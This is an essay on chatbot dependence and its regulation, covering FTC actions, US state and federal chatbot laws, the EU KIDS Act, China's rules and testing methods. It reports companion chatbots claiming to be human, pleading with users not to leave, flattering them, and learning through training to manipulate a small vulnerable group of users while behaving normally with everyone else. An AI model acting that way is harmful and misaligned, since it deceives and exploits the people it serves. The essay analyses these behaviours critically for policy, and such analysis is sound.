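Persistent use would be harder to interpret for chatbots than it was for social media, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may become more useful to the people who return to it. Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation alone does not make people worse off. Users' demand for limits on their own use would be better evidence of a self-control problem.

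Time spent is a poor measure of how much people rely on chatbots for thinking, because a student can get an entire essay in two minutes. Researchers could instead let students lock the chatbot until they have written a first draft, and count how many do. They would also need to recruit heavy users, because people in the trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, which leaves little room to cut back.

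### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is *deceptive* if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits do not outweigh the injury.

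A chatbot that claims to be human is a fairly clear case of deception. According to a letter to the FTC from the US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), an AI companion repeatedly assured a Mr. Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke, that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. A company might also deceive customers by advertising its companion as a cure for loneliness when its own data showed that users became lonelier.

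Unfairness is harder to prove. The woman who stays up until midnight loses little, though small losses to many people can count as a substantial injury. The company would argue that she could have avoided the loss by closing the app. Her case would be stronger if the company had hidden the time-limit setting or made the chatbot beg her to stay.

The phone experiment gives some support to both sides. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent, so most knew roughly how much they would use their phones. But many of them cut back when they got a tool that let them hold themselves to a plan, which suggests that knowing about the problem was not enough to make them cut back.

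A product can be popular without being unfair. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would reject if they chose in advance, from features that people simply enjoy. Both can increase use, but only addictive features make people worse off in the long run. A regulator could test a feature by asking users today whether they want it switched on tomorrow.

### The FTC's inquiry and what followed

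In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 for the inquiry, which focused on children and teenagers. The agency asked how the companies made money from engagement, approved characters, tested for harm, told users and parents about risks, and enforced age limits.

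The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. The orders could still produce evidence that outside researchers lack, such as a company's own tests of whether a feature harms users. In February 2026, Scott and Gillibrand urged the commission to examine the effects on older adults as well.

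In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on a different kind of deception. It said AI developers probably deceive customers if they steer a model's answers toward goals users do not expect without clearly disclosing it. The proposal is about accuracy, though on its face the same reasoning could apply to a companion that a company had secretly tuned to prolong conversations. Keith Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) objects that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived customer.

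State attorneys general have been more active in cases about companion chatbots, through lawsuits and investigations. When Character.AI's parent company went bankrupt, 40 of them asked that any sale of the business include protections for users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had stored private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. The attorneys general also worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on what minors could do, whereas a legal requirement would bind the buyer too.

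### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both are mainly about disclosure and suicide prevention.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship | AI that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Disclosure that it is AI | To all users | To anyone who could reasonably be misled, and to all known minors |
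| Reminders | Every three hours, for all users | Every three hours, for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Crisis procedure | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | The same, and publish the procedure |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's law also requires companies to keep sexual content away from minors. Users can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies about possible class actions. But a user still has to prove an injury, which may be difficult if the only complaint is that they often stayed up too late using the chatbot.

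By late August 2026, governors in 15 states had signed chatbot laws, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The laws take effect on different dates. The table groups the states by how often a company must remind users that they are talking to AI or, in some cases, suggest that they take a break.

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
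| Every three hours for everyone, and hourly for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Hourly for minors | Hawaii |
| Every three hours for minors | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Disclosure but no fixed interval | Maine, Utah |
| No regular disclosure | New Hampshire |

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) compared the laws of 12 of these states, leaving out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, and found that they shared a basic structure. All users get disclosure and some protection against self-harm. Minors also get limits on sexual content, on some human-like behavior and on some manipulative ways of keeping them engaged. The company that offers the chatbot to the public has to comply, even if another company built the underlying model.

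The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska include any public AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not the company designed it as a companion. A law limited to companions could miss people who become attached to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people who use AI for emotional support use. A broad law covers these users but also puts duties on services that pose little risk of dependence.

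Companies have an interest in where lawmakers draw this line. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported in September that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. By November, lawmakers in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026).

Illinois, Nevada and Utah bar AI from providing therapy independently but allow limited uses, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*.

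### Bills in Congress

As of late August 2026, Congress had not passed a law on companion chatbots. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, passing the House 267 to 117 on June 29. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require parental controls for chatbots and for design features that encourage compulsive use. States could still pass stricter laws.

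Several senators thought the House bill was too weak and preferred a "duty of care", which would require online platforms to prevent harms to children such as depression and eating disorders. In August, a Senate committee approved four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before anything could become law.

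Senators have also proposed bills specifically about chatbots:

- The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. It has passed committee.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Edward Markey, has also passed committee.
- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds partly to worries about "unhealthy emotional dependence", as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports.
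- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### Paternalism

Critics object that the government should not decide how long people talk to a chatbot. Fentonmiller compares the FTC's AI proposal to its 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, which led Congress to curb the agency's powers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes legal time limits and what she calls the "addiction" narrative, and would instead give parents better controls.

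The self-control model partly supports this objection, because a regulator can't observe anyone's β. In the phone study, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. A mandatory limit would inconvenience these people and might not help them at all.

The best reply is that a regulator can help people follow their own plans without choosing those plans. Allcott and colleagues suggest that companies could prompt users to set limits, or start with a default limit that users can change or turn off. Users who are happy with their usage would lose a few seconds. Someone who wanted to stop at 11 p.m. would get help then, especially if removing the limit took a few minutes, because the temptation might pass while she waited.

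This reply is weaker for children, who may not have settled views about how much use is good for them. Leaving the choice to parents is also disputed. Ambrose praises the CHATBOT Act's emphasis on parents, but Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argues that it would impose one approach on households that differ.

### Weak disclosures

Most people who use a companion app already know that it is a machine. Telling the late-night chatter in the example that the chatbot is AI changes neither the harm of 8 from the next day's tiredness nor her β of 0.6. Warning her about the tiredness would not change her mind either, because she keeps talking even when she knows the full harm. The warning could help someone with the same β who valued the hour at 4 and expected a harm of only 3. She would discount that harm to 1.8 and stay up, but if she knew the true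 harm was 8, she would discount it to 4.8 and go to bed. Ambrose is also skeptical of relying on warning labels.

The three-hour interval is also long. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours without a break gets one reminder, and someone who talks for two hours every night never gets one. Hourly reminders would reach more people, though users might learn to dismiss them.

Disclosures cost companies little and are still worth having for people who are confused about what they are talking to, as Mr. Wongbandue seems to have been. A regulator who wants to reduce overuse could make the reminder more useful by adding a pause or showing users how long they had planned to stay. Companies could compare these versions by randomly assigning them to users.

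### Age checks and free speech

Special rules for minors give companies a reason to find out users' ages. Mullin, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote that the KIDS Act would push companies to collect more information about age even though it does not explicitly require age checks. He expects them to rely on driver's licenses, passports, face scans and systems that guess age from people's activity. For a companion app, this could link a person's identity to intimate conversations. In Pennsylvania, a senior Republican criticized a chatbot bill as invasive before the state House passed it in September 2026, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

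Ambrose suggests that parents mark a device as belonging to a child, so that apps can check for the mark without asking for documents. This would protect privacy better, but it depends on parents using it and would not cover a teenager who borrows an adult's phone. Protections that apply to everyone, such as New York's reminders, avoid the problem because they do not require the company to know anyone's age.

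The free-speech objection is that a chatbot's words and a company's choices about them are protected expression. Fentonmiller cites Supreme Court decisions that gave video games full First Amendment protection and treated platforms' choices about content as editorial judgment. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that the KIDS Act would let the government redesign the places where people speak.

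The strength of this objection depends on the rule. US courts are generally more willing to let governments require short factual disclosures from businesses than limit what businesses can say. A requirement to tell users they are talking to AI is therefore easier to defend than a ban on a companion chatbot saying "I'll miss you". Trial judges in Florida and California have let dependence-related lawsuits proceed despite free-speech objections, but their rulings concerned particular claims and do not settle whether the new state laws are constitutional.

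### Conflicting state rules

Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without doing much to protect children. A small company might have to check 15 definitions of "chatbot" before releasing a product, while Google or OpenAI can afford lawyers to do it. Eichen and Leong are less worried and call the laws "more alike than they are different". A company could satisfy every interval in the table by reminding all users hourly, although that would annoy some adults in states that do not require it.

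A conflict between state and federal rules could be more serious. In its July proposal, the FTC also warned companies that changing AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could deceive consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company that altered a companion's replies to meet a state's rules on manipulation might worry about breaking federal law. It could reduce the risk by telling users what it had changed and why.

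A single federal standard would make compliance simpler, but it could also block states from trying stronger protections. The House bill compromises by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, so some differences between states would remain. Researchers could at least learn which rules work by comparing how much people used chatbots before and after each state's law took effect.

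## Chatbot dependence as a design problem

Unlike a reminder every three hours, a design rule changes the chatbot itself. Britain used this kind of rule to slow down online slot games. To justify such a rule for chatbots, a regulator needs evidence that a particular feature deepens reliance or makes the chatbot harder to leave, and that removing it would not harm users more than it helps them.

Shen and colleagues describe earlier research on features that may contribute to chatbot dependence: unpredictable, empathetic and agreeable replies, notifications, and answers that appear on the screen immediately. Researchers have tested some of these features in experiments, but often for only a single session.

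### Flattery and simulated affection

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it praises users or agrees with them whether or not they are right. Sycophancy could foster dependence because people enjoy agreement and get it less reliably from their friends. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, comparing sycophantic replies about personal conflicts with less sycophantic ones. Participants who received the sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

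This is good evidence that flattery makes a chatbot more attractive and its advice worse. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because people also want to return to a product that has helped them. Some agreement is also useful, such as telling a nervous student who has solved an equation correctly that she is right.

Chatbots that simulate affection produce messages about missing or loving the user, who may start to feel that he owes something in return. Some companions also pose as people. When Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several of them in November 2026 whether they were human, a Character.AI chatbot playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Most adults would take that as part of the act, but a child or a confused person might not.

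In the best experiment on affection, a British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a chatbot increased attachment without making people better off. Warmth is still useful, because feeling heard is the main reason companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while.

Making a chatbot warmer can also make it more flattering, even if the developer only wanted it to be kinder. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

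### Memory and constant availability

A chatbot with memory stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. If it brings up yesterday's argument with a user's sister, it seems to know the user. Memory also makes leaving harder, because the user would have to explain her life again to a new chatbot.

Memory may strengthen flattery too. Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and tested how models replied with and without that context. Models tended to agree with users more when they had the context, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. But the researchers measured the models' replies, not users' attachment. To test whether memory affects attachment, a company could switch it off for a random half of its users and follow both groups for months. The company would also have to measure what users lost without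 memory, such as a chatbot tutor's record of which topics a student finds hard.

A chatbot is always available, while a friend eventually has to go to bed. It is plausible that a lonely person could therefore get used to turning to the chatbot first when they feel low, but there is little evidence for this. The closest comparison is with China's limits on gaming hours, after which many young players switched to other activities on their phones.

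Availability is also one of a chatbot's most useful features, because someone in distress at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. A company could let users choose a closing time and keep crisis help available after it. Many people in the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues accepted similar limits without being paid to.

### Pleas not to leave and notifications

The evidence is much better for pleas to stay. De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps in 2025 and found that about four in ten received a manipulative reply. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something they would miss. One app, designed for well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can evidently work without them.

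The team then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who got manipulative replies sent up to 14 times as many messages as people who got neutral ones. The baseline was low, since most people who say goodbye then leave. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The same tactics made them more likely to want to quit the app, so a company that counted only messages could mistake replies from irritated users for a sign of success.

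A plea to stay can also come from the app itself. Shen and colleagues report that in 2025 Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

A chatbot's pleas to stay are of almost no use to the person leaving. The exception is when a user has just mentioned suicide, and asking whether he is safe is worth the delay. A rule against obstructing exit would have to allow that question.

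A chatbot notification such as "I've been thinking about you" gives someone who has left the app a reason to reopen it, even at work or in bed. Most of the evidence on notifications comes from phones in general. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone users to different notification settings for two weeks. People who received notifications in three daily batches felt less stressed and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. Those who received none were more anxious and got few of the benefits. Batching might therefore be better than a ban, and it would still allow a medication reminder that the user had asked for.

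### How training can produce dependence by accident

A company can make users dependent on its chatbot without anyone deciding to. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, building a scoring model that predicts those preferences, and adjusting the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. If the people comparing answers slightly prefer flattery, the chatbot can learn to flatter users heavily.

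In an idealized version of this training, the result is:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(advantage ÷ λ)

The advantage is how much higher a flattering answer scores, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the training keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. Suppose people prefer the flattering answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. Under a standard scoring model, the advantage is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e^(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to flatter in 10 percent of its answers would now do so in about 45 percent.

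OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway.

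Averages can also hide a chatbot's effects on a small group of users. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users might react differently, but a company that checked only typical conversations would probably miss this pattern.

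Selecting for engagement can have the same effect without any further training. If a company compares two versions and keeps the one that brings more people back the next day, it may select a plea or a clingy tone that no designer asked for. It also has a financial reason not to examine why that version did better. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, argues that closer emotional bonds are more lucrative for providers. That gives providers a motive, but it does not show that any particular feature was deliberate. A rule based on a feature's likely effects would not require proof of intent.

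### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed such a rule on September 17, 2026, in its EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American KIDS Act. The stated purpose of the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems while keeping the rules consistent across the EU. In early December it was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments may change the text and must agree on it before it can become law.

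Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviors that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
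- assess the risks before release;
- keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small companies are exempt from this duty.

A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game would not be allowed to turn on automatically or appear prominently, and minors would need an easy way to opt out.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The act's text is narrower than her statement and does not ban companions or emotional conversation. A chatbot could still comfort a 15-year-old after a bad day at school, though it probably could not tell her that nobody else understands her.

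The Commission was right to include general chatbots. A Virginia legislative report, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), concluded that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. A law limited to companions would also encourage companies to relabel their products.

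Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has confirmed with an age check that the user is over 18. An adult who refuses the check could therefore, like minors, lose the chatbot's memory. Some adults might welcome that, but others would have to give up either privacy or a useful feature.

The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots and would leave parents to control access to them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions how well this would work, using a June 2026 survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26 percent according to parents. Of the children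 that age who used generative AI, 14 percent confided in it. Only 32 percent of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

In the survey, 59 percent of teenagers who used AI companions also said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 percent of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns against reading these figures as rates of addiction. The gap is a reason to study how companions differ from other chatbots, but it may also reflect differences between the two groups of teenagers.

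The proposal is weak on notifications. Article 9 lists features that encourage compulsive use, including notifications meant to bring minors back and penalties for not returning regularly, but it applies only to social media and video platforms. A regulator who objected to a companion chatbot's "I miss you" notification would have to rely on the more general wording of Article 14.

Authorities that already supervise AI systems under the EU's AI Act would enforce Article 14. They would find the relevant behavior hard to detect, because most of it happens in private conversations and it can build up over weeks. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, tells him it missed him and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, so inspectors would have to read long conversations, run their own tests or rely on the company's tests.

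Roeingh sees another gap in Article 14, which does not expressly cover how companies train their models. This may matter less than it seems, because the article covers "system behaviors". A provider would therefore be responsible for a clingy chatbot whether a designer wrote its lines or training produced them.

### The memory problem

The proposed limit on memory has the clearest drawback. A 15-year-old might tell a chatbot on Monday night that she has thought about killing herself, then ask on Tuesday how many of her mother's sleeping pills are safe to take. Monday's message is a strong reason to direct her to help at once, but a chatbot without access to it may treat the question as routine.

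The safety exception is meant for cases like this, but it leaves open how much information a company should keep. The system can't predict on Monday which details will matter on Tuesday. The company needs to keep enough to preserve the warning without keeping everything in case it becomes relevant, which would make the rule meaningless.

One solution is to store a short safety note instead of the conversation. The note could record that the user mentioned suicide, when she mentioned it, and whether she received information about a crisis line. It would omit details such as her favorite song or her quarrel with her father, because remembering these makes a companion seem like an old friend. The note could expire after a fixed period unless she raised the subject again. The chatbot would use it only to respond more carefully, not to open the next conversation with "I was worried about you all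 night".

These notes would often be wrong. Suppose 150 of 100,000 teenage users mention suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The detector would produce 135 correct notes and about 1,000 mistaken ones. That many mistakes are tolerable if a note only makes the chatbot more careful when answering questions about pills, but not if it automatically alerts parents or the police.

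Forgetting also has limits as a way to prevent attachment. A teenager can spend four hours in one conversation, and a chatbot can be affectionate throughout it without stored memory. If the app never starts a new conversation, it may be unclear what counts as an earlier one. The law would have to define this, perhaps by treating a night's break as the end of a conversation.

People can usually change a default, so "by default" leaves open who could switch memory on. If a minor could do it with one tap, many would, and an app could keep suggesting it. If only a parent could do it, a chatbot tutor could keep useful records with the family's agreement. A third option is to separate memory of schoolwork from memory of feelings, so that a chatbot could remember that a student struggles with fractions but not that she felt lonely on Sunday.

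### China's rules on human-like AI

China already has binding rules on chatbot dependence, which took effect on July 15, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China drew them up with four other government bodies. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, the rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video, but not customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research.

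The rules forbid companies to "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage users' real relationships, as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Providers must also detect emotional distress and step in during a crisis. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must display a noticeable alert that the content comes from AI. After more than two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user of the time. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately and may not prolong the conversation.

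China's chatbot rules regulate companies, so an adult who falls in love with a chatbot breaks none of them. Press claims of a ban on falling in love with AI are wrong. The restriction on romance concerns children. A romantic chatbot for adults can remain legal, but the company may not use it to induce dependence.

The mistake is understandable, because companies went further. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI platforms, suspended features that let users create romantic partners, recreations of dead relatives and other custom characters. For an adult who lost a virtual partner, this had much the same effect as a ban. The companies may have judged it safer to remove these features than to try to prove that the features did not cause dependence.

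| | EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| Users covered | Minors, and anyone whose age the provider has not established | All ages, with restrictions on romance for children |
| Services covered | AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Services offering sustained emotional interaction |
| Dependence | No simulated relationships likely to create it | No inducing it, and an alert when a user shows signs of it |
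| Earlier conversations | No reuse by default, except for safety | Users control their personal data |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards | Safety evaluations |

The exit rule has the best evidence, because the experiments on goodbyes showed that pleas to stay keep people in conversations they are not enjoying. The alert and the time reminder have the same weaknesses as the disclosures that American states require.

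The duty to recognize dependence also requires companies to watch users' conversations closely, and detecting it more accurately requires knowing more about those users. Someone might be willing to tell a chatbot about his marriage but not want a system to assess his emotional state as he does so.

### How a developer could test for dependence

Both sets of rules assume that a company can tell whether its product causes dependence. No single test can establish this, but several together could come close.

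| When | Method | What to measure | Length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Conversations with simulated users | Replies that flatter, plead or discourage human contact | Hundreds of simulated sessions | The previous version |
| Before release | Randomized trial with adult volunteers | Failed attempts to cut down, time with other people, sleep | At least three months | The same chatbot without the feature |
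| After release | A random group of users without the feature | The same outcomes | A year | Users with the feature |
| After release | Clinical interviews with heavy users | Impairment at work, school or home | A year | Lighter users who were similar at the start |

Simulated conversations are cheap enough for a company to repeat before every release. Testers might program a simulated user to say goodbye 500 times, or to mention canceling dinner with a friend to keep chatting. They count how often the chatbot pleads with the user to stay or encourages the cancellation. These tests show how the chatbot behaves but not how people respond to it.

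The company needs a trial for that. The trial could compare planned with actual use, as the phone experiment did, and record each week whether participants tried to cut down and failed. The company could also ask all participants to stop using the chatbot for a week and see who went back to it despite sincerely trying to stay away.

A trial's comparison group matters as much as its outcome measure. If all participants use a chatbot with memory, the trial cannot show what effect memory has. Removing a suspect feature for some users is also a more ethical test than adding it for others, especially when the feature is a plea for the user to stay.

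Serious dependence is probably rare, so the trial has to be large. If 1 percent of users develop a problem without the feature and 1.5 percent do with it, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group, far more than the British trial had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many, which is a good argument for requiring the largest providers to run such trials.

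It should also decide in advance how large a difference would make it remove the feature. Otherwise it could call almost any increase small after seeing the results.

### What companies test and publish

Companies have mostly published results from the first kind of test. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, its automated grader rated 97 percent of an updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. The company also estimated that the update cut unacceptable replies in actual use by about 80 percent.

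These figures suggest that developers can change a chatbot's behavior quickly once they measure it, but they do not show that fewer users became dependent. OpenAI chose the conversations, defined an acceptable reply and built the grader. A chatbot could pass the test and still keep someone up until four in the morning with an open-ended fantasy story that contained no affection.

Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy. In 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that runs simulated conversations and grades the replies, so outsiders can run similar tests. But they cannot run long trials inside a product, because only the company can decide which users get which features.

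Lawmakers could require more. Two Democrats in the US House proposed a bill in July 2026 that would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence and disable harmful design features for minors (Whitford, 2026, for the legal news service MLex). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but calls for clearer definitions and independent verification of the protections. Verification matters because a company that finds a harmful effect has to choose between publishing it and keeping a feature that makes money. An independent auditor could check the test plan before the trial and the data afterwards.

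### The missing definition of dependency

Critics can fairly object that Article 14 would punish companies for causing something nobody has defined. Roeingh points out that a child may return to the same companion, confide in it and find comfort without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Consistently kind replies may be enough to make a chatbot feel like a friend, even if it never calls itself one. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to every teenager, including those who would benefit from some warmth.

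Researchers have not given regulators a settled way to measure chatbot dependence. Some questionnaires count affection or trust as dependence, so the same product could pass one test and fail another.

Laws often use broad terms and leave regulators and courts to define them. Negligence law, for example, requires "reasonable care" without listing every careless act. But a company deciding what to release next month needs more guidance than that, and a small company can't afford to wait for a court ruling.

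A better reply is to combine the general standard with a list of examples, as Article 9 does for social media. The list for chatbots could include pleas when a user says goodbye, claims that the chatbot suffers while the user is away, and advice to avoid friends or family. Companies would know these were forbidden, and an inspector could test for them in an afternoon. The general standard would still cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet, provided the regulator had evidence from a trial that they caused harm.

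For that evidence, the regulator could count people as dependent if they repeatedly fail to cut down their use, or if they give up sleep, school or other people for the chatbot. This definition would exclude a teenager who is fond of a companion chatbot and has a full life. It would also miss early cases, so the list of forbidden tactics should not depend on it.

### Lonely users and the loss of support

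The people most likely to become dependent on a companion may also benefit most from it. Beijing Review's article describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to a smart speaker every day. Her memory is poor, and the speaker never gets impatient when she repeats a question. "I feel much more at ease," she said. A rule that made the speaker colder or removed its memory would not obviously help her.

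Ambrose warns against copying bans and age checks from social media policy and prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* similarly calls for consistent European rules that do not limit young people's access to useful tools. Limits on access are a more serious concern for some teenagers. A gay 16-year-old whose parents are hostile, for example, may not be able to ask them to approve the one place where he can talk about being gay.

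The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Users lose almost nothing if a chatbot stops pleading with them when they try to leave, and they can still have the conversation that comforted them. Limits on a chatbot's affection are harder to judge. The British trial found no lasting benefit from warmth, but its participants were ordinary adults, not people who had sought out a companion because they were alone.

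Memory and romance need the most care because some users have already built their lives around them. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users mourned as if a partner had changed overnight. OpenAI restored an older ChatGPT model in August 2025 after users protested its removal. Suddenly withdrawing a feature can hurt users even if the feature was bad for them, so their grief does not prove that it was good. A regulator could apply a new limit to new accounts first and give existing users several months' notice. During that time, the company could let them save their conversations and help those who were struggling find human support.
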